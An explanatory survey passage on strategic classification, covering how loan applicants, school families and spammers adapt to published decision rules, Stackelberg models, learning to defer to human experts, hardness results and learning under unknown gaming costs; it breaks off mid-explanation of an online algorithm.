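# Strategic classification: how people adapt to decision rules, and what that does to systems that defer to humans

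## What changes when people know how they will be judged?

Strategic classification studies what happens when people know something about the rule used to judge them and change their details to get a better outcome. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and its standard model, a game between an institution that publishes a rule and a person who responds to it. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) gives the examples of people who open extra credit accounts before they ask for a loan and university applicants who change schools to raise their class ranking.

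A related problem arises when a machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a human, as might happen in a hospital or on an online platform. Both the people being judged and the human who receives the cases can change their behavior in response, so the system's effect may differ from the one predicted from old records.

### A lender and its old loans

Take a lender that wants to automate its decisions on small loans and holds records of ten thousand old ones. For each loan it knows some facts about the borrower at the time of application, such as income, debts, missed payments and the number of credit accounts. These facts are the features. It also knows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, and this outcome is the label. Features and labels together make up the training data. A learning algorithm searches them for a formula that turns features into a score, so that high scores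 go with repayment. The lender then picks a threshold, say 60 points out of 100, and lends to everyone who reaches it. Formula and threshold together form a classifier, a rule that maps features to a decision. The lender is the decision-maker and the applicant is the decision subject. (Many papers call them principal and agent; Hardt and colleagues call them Jury and Contestant.)

The lender can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is a loan to someone who then defaults, and a false rejection turns away someone who would have repaid. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the best threshold depends on how much each mistake costs.

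The lender tests the rule by setting some of the old loans aside, running the rule on them and counting the mistakes. That count is a fair forecast only if future applicants resemble past ones, meaning that the same combinations of features turn up about as often and are followed by repayment about as often. Nearly all of machine learning rests on this assumption. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the usual theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the process that generates the data.

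Applicants who know how they will be scored can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose a third credit account adds five points to the score. In the old records, people with three accounts repaid more often, mostly because banks had opened those accounts for customers with long, clean histories. Once the lender publishes its formula, an applicant with 56 points can open a third account and apply with 61. He gets the loan though he is no more likely to repay, and the lender makes more false acceptances than it expected. Hardt and colleagues give a similar example from school admissions. Success at school is correlated with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office might want to use that number, but parents who hear of it can buy books that nobody reads.

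Applicants can adapt to a lender's rule even if it isn't published, as long as the lender uses it and they care about the result. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people keep trying to improve their results when the decision-maker withholds the rule, and Hardt and colleagues add that outsiders can often work out a good deal about it from who gets accepted.

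A prediction can change its own target even when nobody tries to game it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. This influence of predictions on what they predict is called performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would disturb the economy it described. Strategic classification is the kind of performativity in which individuals cause the change by choosing their own features with the decision in mind.

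### Goodhart's law, gaming, improvement and lying

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now quote a later, broader version, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, the law would make every public classifier useless. Hardt and colleagues read it that way before they studied how much accuracy a public rule can keep.

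The literal reading is surely too strong. Books are cheap, so a count of books will soon stop being informative once people know it is used to judge them. But no applicant can honestly undo a missed payment from last year, so a record of one should stay informative for longer. How much less informative a measure becomes depends on how hard it is for people to change it and on what else changes when they do.

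That last point separates gaming from improvement. Gaming means changing the features the rule uses without changing the quality it is meant to detect, as the applicant with the new credit account does. Improvement means changing the features by raising the quality itself, as when a student studies more and passes the entrance test, or a borrower finds better-paid work and becomes able to repay the loan. Podimata describes the difference in terms of cause. Some features cause the label, so changing them changes the label too, while others are only correlated with it.

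The original model treats every response as gaming and holds the label fixed. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this assumption as often too restrictive, because the same action can improve both the score and the real outcome. A borrower who pays off a credit card only to raise his score still has less debt afterwards. A separate literature covers whether a decision-maker can steer people towards such actions.

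Lying is a further case, in which an applicant changes only the report, for example by writing a false income on the form. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as conduct that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. The unread books really are in the attic, and an inspector who counted them would find the right number. Later work has been less strict. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) counts lying on a résumé and cheating in an exam as manipulation. The same mathematics covers all these cases, since the person gives something up to change their features while their label stays the same. The distinction still matters a lot in practice, because an audit, which checks whether a reported feature is true, can catch a lie but doesn't help when the books are real but uninformative.

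### Leaders and followers

If people will respond to a rule, the decision-maker should consider their response before choosing the rule. Economists call this kind of situation a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, moves first and cannot take the move back. The other, the follower, sees the move and does whatever is then best for himself. The leader therefore predicts how the follower would respond to each possible move and picks the one that leaves her best off given that response.

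Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan is worth £100 to every applicant and that applicants can raise their scores only by gaming, at £10 a point. That price is the cost function, and the follower's most profitable move given it is his best response. If the lender sets the threshold at 60, everyone who falls short by less than ten points buys the missing points, and she lends to people with honest scores as low as 51. If she foresees this, she can set the threshold at 70. Applicants with honest scores between 60 and 70 then buy the points they need, while those below 60 would have to spend more than the loan is worth. This restores the lender's original dividing line, but at the applicants' expense. People with an honest score of 62 must now spend £80 on a loan they could previously have got without spending anything.

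The example assumes that the lender knows the price of a point, that applicants know the formula and that everyone calculates correctly. Podimata concedes that people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them, and says the assumption that they do comes partly from the theory of Stackelberg games, in which the leader announces her strategy at the start.

The lender could instead refit her formula every year to the latest applicants, as firms commonly do when their data drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a theorem that repeated refitting settles down to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function (the measure of how bad each error is) meets certain conditions on its shape. A stable model is the best fit to the data that arise under it, but some other rule might do better after people had responded to that rule. The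 lender would never learn this from her own records, which contain only responses to the rules she has tried. The leader in a Stackelberg game looks for the rule that does best after people respond to it.

The early examples came from spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled it as a game between a filter and a spammer. On one collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94. When a simulated spammer could add up to twenty innocent words to each message, the same filter missed all 481, while a filter designed to account for the added words missed 93. This test assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs, which makes the result look better than it should. When the two sides took turns adapting, the contest never settled. Words that spammers had added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words began to look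 innocent again. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) then modeled the filter as committing first and the spammer as responding. The resulting filters beat ordinary ones on three of four email collections and did about as well on the fourth, whose messages covered only about three months.

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, only spammers can alter their messages, whereas Hardt and colleagues let anyone respond to the rule, including a good student whom a good college would be glad to admit, so both players can do well at once. Hardt and colleagues describe the earlier work as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a little unfair to Dalvi and colleagues, who gave the filter and the spammer separate payoffs. Hardt and colleagues also define their equilibrium on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer define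 theirs on the sample in hand. Hardt and colleagues therefore have to prove that a rule learned from a sample will also work for applicants not yet seen.

### When the machine passes a case on

So far the classifier has decided every application, but the lender could instead have a loan officer decide some of them. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, describe such a system with three functions. The machine *f* maps an applicant's features *x* to a decision. The expert *h*, here the loan officer, does the same and may have information that the machine lacks. Under the deferral policy *g*, the decision is *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1.

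Most methods build *g* from a reject score *k*(*x*), a number that estimates whether the expert is more likely than the machine to be right about the case. Cases above a cutoff go to the expert, so a high reject score does not mean that the applicant is rejected. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides. A lender who wants coverage of 80% can compute reject scores for a thousand recent applications and put the cutoff at the 80th percentile, so that the two hundred with the highest scores go to the officer.

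Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes are equally serious and the officer's time is free, an ideal policy sends a case to the officer exactly when the officer is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best guess. The machine's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide who should handle a case. If the machine has a 70% chance of being right about an application and the officer has a 65% chance, the machine should decide. If the chances are 90% and 95%, the officer should decide, even though the machine is more likely to be right than it was in the first case.

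Comparing the two in this way distinguishes deferral from the older idea of abstention. A machine abstains when it declines to decide a case, whatever happens to the case next. In the classic treatment, each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the machine abstains when it expects a greater loss from deciding. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that someone usually still has to decide, and that person also makes mistakes. In their example, a system is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. Ordinary abstention would send all such patients to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at spotting them. They proved that abstention is equivalent to deferring to an expert whose expected loss is the same on every case.

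The difference also matters to the applicant. In the model of Alkarmi and colleagues, an applicant benefits only if the machine says yes, so an abstention is no better for him than a refusal. A deferred applicant may still get a yes from the loan officer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) likewise separates the two literatures by what happens after the machine abstains. Work on deferral usually has a human decide and models how well that human performs.

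Two groups of people can adapt to such a system. Decision subjects can change their features to get a favorable decision from the machine, as before, but also to influence whether the machine or a human decides. An applicant would want a high reject score if he thinks the officer is lenient, and a low one if he thinks she is strict.

Experts are the other group whose behavior might change, but the basic theory assumes that it doesn't. Madras and colleagues treat *h* as a fixed, unknown function, and Mozannar and Sontag learn about it from samples of the expert's decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that *h* is fixed. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. That drop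 concerns the time of day, though, and would presumably have occurred without a machine. Separate experiments are needed to test whether experts decide differently because a machine has selected their cases. A policy might also affect experts through their workload. Coverage determines how many files the officer has to review, and Mou and colleagues mention recent work that models an expert's accuracy as a function of accumulated workload. On that view, a lender who lowers coverage to get more of the officer's good judgment may tire the officer and make that judgment worse.

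## How does the strategic classification model work?

Hardt and colleagues define their game with four parts. *X* is the set of feature combinations that people might have, and *D* is a probability distribution showing how common each one is. The target classifier *h* gives the true label of every combination, +1 for the people the decision-maker wants to accept and −1 for everyone else. The cost function *c*(*x*, *y*) gives the cost of changing features *x* into features *y*.

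The decision-maker, who knows *c*, *D* and *h*, moves first by publishing a classifier *f*, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every combination in *X*. The decision subjects see *f* and know what each change would cost. A person who starts with features *x* then picks the features he will show, written Δ(*x*), and the decision-maker applies *f* to those.

The decision-maker's payoff is her accuracy, the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*). She classifies people by the features they end up with but tries to match the label they started with, because the model treats every change as gaming. A decision subject's payoff is *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)), the decision he gets minus what he spent changing his features. His spending doesn't enter her payoff, so a rule that sorts everyone correctly counts as perfect even if it makes thousands of people spend money to no purpose.

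An accepted person receives +1 and a rejected one −1, so acceptance is worth 2 to anyone who would otherwise be rejected. The best response for someone whose present features already satisfy the rule is to change nothing. Anyone else finds the lowest-cost combination of features that would satisfy it and changes to that combination if the cost is below 2. If the cost is above 2, they keep their present features and are rejected. At exactly 2 they are indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that they don't change. If a loan is worth £100 to an applicant, one unit of cost in this model is £50. The limit is 2 because the decisions are written as +1 and −1, and it is 1 in papers that write them as 1 and 0.

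Since she can predict every best response, the decision-maker can in principle work out how accurate each possible *f* would be after people had responded to it. The highest accuracy she could reach in this way is the strategic maximum:

OPT = max over all *f* of Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))].

Hardt and colleagues judge an algorithm by how close it comes to the strategic maximum, which may itself be well below 100%.

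### Counting books

Invented numbers can illustrate the case of the school that counts books. Suppose the number of books at home is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the school wants exactly the children from homes with at least 50, and each added book costs 0.1. A family will then buy fewer than 20 books, because 20 would cost 2.

If the school ignores gaming and sets its threshold at 50, every family with between 30 and 50 books buys enough to reach it. The school wrongly admits these families, which make up 20% of the population. If it allows for gaming, as the lender did, and sets the threshold at 70, only families that started with more than 50 books find it worthwhile to reach 70, and the error disappears. In general, a threshold of *t* admits everyone who started above *t* − 20, so the school should set its threshold 20 above the cutoff it wants.

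The higher threshold forces qualified families with 50 to 70 books to buy ten more on average. The average cost across all qualified families is 0.4, which later work calls the social burden. The total number of books bought stays the same. When the threshold was 50, the 20% of families just below it bought ten books each on average. When it is 70, a different 20%, all of them qualified, buy the same number.

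Raising the threshold works only if it can go high enough. Suppose the school wanted only families with at least 90 books, and that no home could hold more than 100. The highest usable threshold is 100, which lets in everyone above 80, so the school wrongly admits 10% of families. If it turned everyone away instead, it would wrongly reject 10%. No rule does better, so the strategic maximum is 90%.

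### Why one threshold is enough

In the books example a single number describes each family. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem is just as simple for a much wider class of costs, which they call separable. A cost function is separable if it has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

Here *c*₂(*y*) is the cost assigned to features *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the amount deducted for the features *x* a person already has. Every value of *c*₁ must also be a value of *c*₂, so that everyone has some option that costs nothing. In the simplest case *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same function, which gives each combination of features a single value. Moving to a combination with a higher value then costs the difference between the two values, and moving to one with a lower value costs nothing.

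A linear cost is a special case in which each feature has its own cost per unit of increase. The total cost to a person is the sum over all his changes, or zero if that sum is negative. He can therefore offset the cost of increasing one feature by decreasing another.

Suppose the decision-maker publishes a complicated rule full of exceptions. Let *s* be the lowest price among all the combinations she accepts. Someone who needs to change his features has no reason to aim for a combination with a higher price, so he gets in if *s* − *c*₁(*x*) is less than 2 and stays out otherwise. If she then drops the exceptions and accepts every combination priced at *s* or more, the lowest price is still *s*, so the same people get in. She therefore gains nothing from the exceptions and only needs to choose *s*.

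So she can't use any feature that people can change without effort or expense. The school might also ask whether a child enjoys reading, and honest answers might predict success very well, but every applicant would tick "yes" because it takes no effort.

This also explains why Hardt and colleagues' algorithm runs quickly even when the true labels follow a pattern too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, a result they call surprising. The decision-maker doesn't have to learn the pattern, because after people respond she can only separate them by price. This saves computing time but doesn't make her decisions more accurate. If price has little to do with quality, the strategic maximum is low, and even the best possible rule, which the algorithm finds quickly, will be inaccurate.

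### Learning the threshold from examples

A real decision-maker doesn't know the true label of everyone who might apply. In a second version of the game, she knows the cost function but not *D* or *h*, and has to learn a rule from *m* examples with their true labels. The examples show people's features before any gaming, so a lender can't simply use records from years when her rule was public.

For each person in the sample, Algorithm 1 in the paper finds the highest threshold they would still be willing to reach, which is the largest value of *c*₂ between *c*₁(*x*ᵢ) and *c*₁(*x*ᵢ) + 2. It also adds an infinite threshold, which rejects everyone. For each of these *m* + 1 candidate thresholds *s*, it assumes that everyone with *c*₁ of at least *s* − 2 will be accepted and counts how many examples this misclassifies. It then returns the candidate with the fewest mistakes. It doesn't need to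 try thresholds in between, because the count changes only when the threshold passes the highest one that someone in the sample would reach.

Suppose the school has records of five families with 20, 45, 55, 65 and 90 books, and that the last three are qualified. The algorithm would compare these candidates:

| Threshold | Families that would get in | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 books | 20, 45, 55, 65, 90 | 2 |
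| 65 books | 45, 55, 65, 90 | 1 |
| 75 books | 55, 65, 90 | 0 |
| 85 books | 65, 90 | 1 |
| 100 books | 90 | 2 |
| infinite | none | 3 |

It picks 75, which is slightly too high. In the whole population the school would turn away qualified families with 50 to 55 books, an error of 5%. (The table counts families who would have to spend exactly 2 as getting in. The proof avoids this borderline case by assuming that no change costs exactly 2.)

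With more examples the threshold should settle near 70. Let ε be the shortfall from the strategic maximum that the decision-maker will tolerate, and δ the risk she will take of drawing an unlucky sample. Hardt and colleagues prove that she has enough examples if

2√(ln(*m* + 1)/*m*) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8*m*)) ≤ ε/8.

Her accuracy is then at least OPT − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a shortfall of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 400,000 examples, and halving the shortfall slightly more than quadruples that number. The bound covers the worst case and its constants are loose, so she could usually find a good threshold with far fewer examples.

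This guarantee covers one target classifier. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school board that collects data to predict academic success, later uses the same data to recruit basketball players, and then publishes the data for other schools to use. If people train enough rules on one sample, some of those rules will probably fit chance patterns in it. A stronger version of the theorem covers every target classifier in a class *H* at once. It adds a term *R*ₘ(*H*), the Rademacher complexity, to the left side of the formula. This term measures how well the classifiers in *H* can match labels chosen by coin flips, and a class that can match almost any labels needs more data.

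### Costs that don't fit on one scale

Many ordinary costs aren't separable. An applicant might be able to improve his record by retaking a test or by changing schools. Each route has its own cost scale, and he would choose the one with the lower cost. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to costs that are the minimum of *k* separable costs. The decision-maker sets a threshold on each of the *k* scales and accepts only people who pass all of them, because a combination of features is hard to reach only if every route to it has a high cost.

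The number of examples she needs grows roughly in proportion to *k*, but the computing time grows like *m* to the power *k*. With 1,000 examples, she would have to compare about a thousand candidates for one scale and about a billion for three. In principle, the method can handle any cost function on a finite population, because every such function is the minimum of some set of separable costs. But that set may need as many as |*X*|² members, which makes the method useless for large populations unless the costs have some simple structure. For example, if everyone lies close to one of a few representative points, *k* depends only on the number of those points.

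Some costs also make it harder to learn from examples. In the books example, adding books costs money and removing them costs nothing. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, consider people on a line who can move up to a fixed distance in either direction. They measure the richness of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptance and rejection. A class is learnable from a finite sample only if this number is finite.

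A simple version of the construction has one rule for every subset of the numbers 1 to *n*. Each rule accepts a point slightly to the right of every number in its subset, with a different offset for each subset. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If everyone can move by up to a third, a person at 4⅓ can reach the accepted point near 4 whenever 4 is in the subset, whatever the offset. After people respond, the rules can therefore produce every pattern on *n* people. The full construction makes this VC dimension infinite.

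Nobody would use such rules in practice, and Filmus and colleagues show that the problem does not arise if both the rules and the possible moves can be described by formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons. That covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) had already shown that, in general, a number of examples proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for learning, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class after people have responded.

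### Why the best rule can be hard to compute

Even a decision-maker who knew everyone's true label might be unable to find the best rule. Hardt and colleagues prove this for costs that form a metric, which means that, like distances, they are the same in both directions and going through a third point never lowers the cost of a change. They show that a fast algorithm for finding a nearly optimal rule would also give a fast way to solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is made up of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations). The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal.

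The proof turns a formula into a population in which every change of features costs either 1.5 or 2.5. People will pay 1.5 but not 2.5, so each of them can only move to features close to his own. The population consists of the following people:

- For every pair of clauses there is a group of qualified people, the pair group.
- For every literal in every clause there is a group of unqualified people, the literal group.
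- For every two literals that come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, there is one unqualified person, the link. The link is close to the two literal groups and to the pair group for their clauses.
- One enormous unqualified group, the blocker, is close to all the pair groups.

The decision-maker wants to accept each pair group. If she accepts the group's own features, the blocker moves there too and ruins her accuracy. She can instead accept the features of a link, and the pair group will move there, but so will two unqualified literal groups.

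With three clauses, each pair group has weight 2*K* and each literal group has weight 5*K*/3, where *K* is a large number. If she accepts one link, she gains 2*K* and loses 10*K*/3. If she accepts three links that share just three literal groups, she gains 6*K* and loses 5*K*. She therefore gains more than she loses only if she can choose one literal from each clause with no two contradicting each other, which is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

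This makes the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. However, the theorem only covers getting within 1/|*X*|^η of the strategic maximum, for any constant η above zero, and this margin shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within, say, one percentage point.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) helps explain where the difficulty comes from. Its model specifies only who can pass for whom, not how much effort or money it takes. Suppose this relation is transitive, so that if Ann can pass for Bob and Bob can pass for Carl, Ann can pass for Carl. The decision-maker then loses nothing by considering only rules under which nobody gains by pretending. The best of these rules can be found quickly by computing a minimum cut, which splits a network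 in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. Without transitivity, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if the only decisions are accept and reject and everybody wants to be accepted.

In the books example, the relation "will pay to reach" isn't transitive. A family with 35 books will pay to reach 50, and a family with 50 will pay to reach 65, but a family with 35 won't pay to reach 65. The school's threshold of 70 depends on this. It achieves perfect accuracy only because qualified families with 50 to 70 books game the rule by buying more. A rule that accepted those families as they were would also let in families with fewer than 50. The example is still easy to solve because all the families lie on one scale.

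A decision-maker who cannot find the best rule might start from any reasonable rule and keep switching single decisions as long as each switch helps. She would hope to reach a local optimum, a rule that no single switch can improve. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even a local optimum is hard, including when costs form a metric.

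The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues uses a network whose connections have weights. A cut divides the nodes into two sides, and its value is the total weight of the connections between the sides. No known polynomial-time method always finds a locally optimal cut, meaning one that moving a single node to the other side can't improve. The researchers translate the network into a population in which unqualified people represent the nodes and qualified people represent the connections. Each connection also gets some unqualified people, so that the decision-maker gains nothing by accepting the qualified ones directly. If she accepts the features of a node, the qualified people on its connections can adopt those features and be accepted. Her accuracy then changes in proportion to how much the cut's value changes when that node switches sides, so a locally optimal rule would give a locally optimal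 cut. This kind of difficulty is called PLS-hardness.

The result depends on some people counting far more than others. If all *n* people in a population count equally, every useful switch increases the number of people classified correctly by at least one, so the search stops after at most *n* switches. Equal weights don't make it easier to find the best rule overall, because the 3SAT proof already uses a uniform population.

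### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people post tips about places. The data contained 7,076 posts, half of them spam. They kept the 15 of the 60 recorded features that earlier research had found most useful for identifying spam, and rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues then wrote a linear cost function by hand. The costs represent lost revenue, since a spammer can delete a link from a post but the post may then earn nothing. Seven features, including the numbers of links, email addresses and phone numbers, got a weight of −1 because they are costly to reduce. Four features, such as the number of followers, got a weight of 1 because they are costly to increase. The last four, including the numbers of words and capital letters, got 0.1 because they cost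 little to increase. They admit that the exact values are rather arbitrary.

The researchers simulated the spammers by calculating how one would respond to each classifier, and they deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs. The algorithm assumed a purely linear cost, while the spammers' true cost was a mixture of the linear cost and the squared distance between the old features and the new ones. The researchers also added random noise to the weights in the algorithm's assumed cost, which in one comparison turned the vector of weights by about 23 degrees. They also varied how far spammers were willing to go.

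They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for the straight boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Their algorithm did better than the SVM with even a small amount of gaming, and it still did better when there were large errors in the assumed costs. They also tried a hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed cost function, treating the SVM's score as a feature that is hard to fake. The hybrid was often more accurate than their original algorithm. At one extreme, it keeps the SVM's weights and only moves the threshold, much as the school moved its threshold from 50 to 70.

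Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, reran the experiment and got less encouraging results. An ordinary linear classifier, which ignores gaming, was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed it and about 54% of the time when people did. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the true cost was almost linear. As the squared-distance part of the cost grew, its accuracy soon fell to 50%, below that of the ordinary classifier. The algorithm's robustness to errors therefore seems to depend a good deal on how large the errors are and how much people game.

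With linear costs, people can offset the cost of changing one feature by changing another. Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that everyone can therefore find a free change that gets them accepted, unless the classifier weights the features exactly in proportion to their costs. Algorithm 1 therefore has to use the cost weights, which were rough guesses made by hand, and 69% may be about as well as those weights can separate spam from other posts. Adding squared distance to the cost function makes every change costly. Other features then become useful again, but an algorithm that assumes linear costs won't use them.

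Levanon and Rosenfeld propose a different method that simulates people's responses during training and adjusts the classifier to perform well on the changed features. It recovered almost all the lost accuracy, reaching about 80% once squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost. The comparison favors this method, because they trained it on the same cost function that the simulated spammers used. Podimata adds that the method has no theoretical guarantee and relies on smoothing out people's responses, which may not suit the situations that motivated the field. In those situations, a person who falls just short of a threshold typically makes either the whole change or none.

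### Assumptions that later work relaxes

In the original model, one decision-maker chooses a rule once. In the online version, people arrive one at a time, and she can change the rule after each of them. Researchers count how many more mistakes she makes than the best fixed rule would have made, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. Podimata reports that familiar methods can fail badly here. For example, the halving algorithm follows the majority vote of all the rules that still fit the evidence. It makes only a limited number of mistakes on ordinary data, but may keep making them forever when people game it.

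The model also assumes that people all want to be accepted, value acceptance equally and face the same costs. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) mentions work in which some people prefer a negative decision. Such differences can make the computation much harder. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, finding the linear rule that best fits the training data becomes NP-hard if people have the same costs but want different things, or if costs differ from person to person, even when people's interests are essentially opposed to the decision-maker's.

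Most work after the original paper uses linear rules, largely because the best response to them has a simple formula. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* is one of the few papers that drop this restriction. Other papers let people move only along the connections of a network, which suits features that change in steps, such as a qualification that someone either has or lacks. Podimata credits Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg with showing that the decision-maker sometimes has to choose at random between several rules to be as accurate as possible, although a lender or school that decided partly by lottery might run into legal trouble.

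Other papers relax the assumptions that people know the rule exactly and always find their best response, and that their labels never change. Still others drop the assumption that the decision-maker knows the cost function. Both the choice of threshold and the results of the spam experiment depend on that function.

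## What if the decision-maker does not know what gaming costs?

The school that counts books could choose a threshold of 70 only because it knew that each added book costs a family 0.1. If a book really costs 0.05, families will buy almost 40, and the same threshold admits everyone who started above 30. The school then wrongly admits 20% of families. If a book costs 0.2, families will buy fewer than ten, and the school turns away the qualified families who started with 50 to 60.

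### Choosing a rule once

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, consider a decision-maker who must commit to one rule before seeing how people respond. Their examples are financial regulation, where repeated trials may be too costly, and school testing, where repeated trials may be unethical. They prove that even a tiny error in the assumed cost can ruin a rule that would otherwise be perfect.

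The proof uses a population in which qualified and unqualified people are very close to the ideal boundary, on opposite sides of it. Suppose every family has either 49 or 51 books, and only those with 51 qualify. At 0.10 a book, a threshold of 70 separates them perfectly, because the qualified families need to spend 1.9 and the others would have to spend 2.1. At 0.12 a book, the qualified families would have to spend 2.28, so nobody gets in. A threshold of 67 separates them perfectly at 0.12 but admits everyone at 0.10. If a third of the families are qualified, the school misjudges a third of all families when it sets 70 and the cost is 0.12, and two thirds when it sets 67 and the cost is 0.10. However close together the two costs are, some population lies close enough to the boundary to produce this result.

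Few real populations look like that, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also work out a milder case. The qualified and unqualified people form two bell-shaped groups of equal size, each with spread σ and with its center at distance *m* from the boundary. If the decision-maker misjudges how far people will move by a distance *e*, her error rate rises by

Φ(*m*/σ) − ½[Φ((*m* − *e*)/σ) + Φ((*m* + *e*)/σ)],

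where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *m* is 2σ, the best rule is wrong about 2.3% of people. Misjudging the movement by σ raises this to 8%, and misjudging it by 2σ raises it to 25%.

Errors in estimating the cost of changing a feature do the most damage when that cost is low. Someone willing to spend 2 can add 20 units of a feature if each costs 0.10, but 40 if each costs 0.05. If a unit costs about 1, the same error of 0.05 only changes the number from 2 to about 2.1.

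A decision-maker who assumes that gaming costs very little and sets a high threshold risks excluding qualified people, who may also need to change their features to meet it. The threshold of 70 excluded them when books cost 0.12.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead have the decision-maker list all the costs she considers plausible and choose the rule with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose the school knows that a book costs between 0.10 and 0.12, and that families are spread evenly between 0 and 100 books. A threshold of about 68.3 then keeps the error below 2% at any price in the range. For problems with many features, their algorithm repeatedly finds the listed cost under which the current rule does worst and adjusts the rule to do better under that cost. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true cost isn't on the list. Listing more costs doesn't always solve this, because there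 may be no single rule that does well under all of them. For example, if every family has either 49 or 51 books, no threshold works at both 0.10 and 0.12.

### Learning from each response

A decision-maker who can keep changing her rule has another source of information, because people's responses tell her something about their costs. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study the following sequence, which repeats for each person:

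1. The decision-maker publishes a linear rule with weights *β*.
2. A person arrives whose original features and cost function she never sees.
3. He shows her the features that suit him best under *β*.
4. She classifies him, then learns his true label and how large her loss was.

Stackelberg regret measures the decision-maker's performance as her total loss minus what the best fixed rule would have lost after people responded to it. She can't calculate this from her records because they don't show how people would have responded to that rule. The paper's algorithm therefore makes a small random change to the weights for each person and observes the loss. Over many people, the results show which direction of change reduces the loss.

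With *n* people and *d* features, the regret grows at most in proportion to √*d* · *n*^(3/4). The bound on the average excess loss per person therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many people.

The method requires that a small change in the rule produce only a small change in behavior. To ensure this, Dong and colleagues assume that each person wants the highest possible score, rather than just a pass, and that doubling the size of a change more than doubles its cost, as with squared distance. They also assume that only unqualified people respond to the rule. Otherwise the best spam filter might be one that honest senders could get past only by doctoring their own emails.

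With a pass mark, a person makes either the whole change or none, so a small experiment may reveal nothing. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study this harder case but assume the decision-maker knows more. She has a graph of which features each person could adopt, though she still sees only the features he finally presents. She also has a list *H* of candidate rules, at least one of which would make no mistakes after people responded to it.

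Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the halving algorithm, which follows the majority vote of the candidate rules, can keep making mistakes forever. In concrete terms, suppose that an applicant without a certificate can obtain any one of ten, and that each of ten candidate rules accepts a different certificate. Every applicant is qualified and arrives without one. Any of the ten rules would classify them all correctly, because they would get the certificate it accepts. But only one rule accepts each certificate, so the majority vote rejects them all. The applicant therefore has no reason to get a certificate, and the decision-maker wrongly rejects him. She can't discard any rule, since each would have been right if used alone, so she makes the same mistake with the next applicant.

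Their remedy is to accept on far fewer votes. Let Δ be the largest number of alternatives open to anyone. The decision-maker accepts a set of features if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. After each mistake she can then discard at least that share of the rules:

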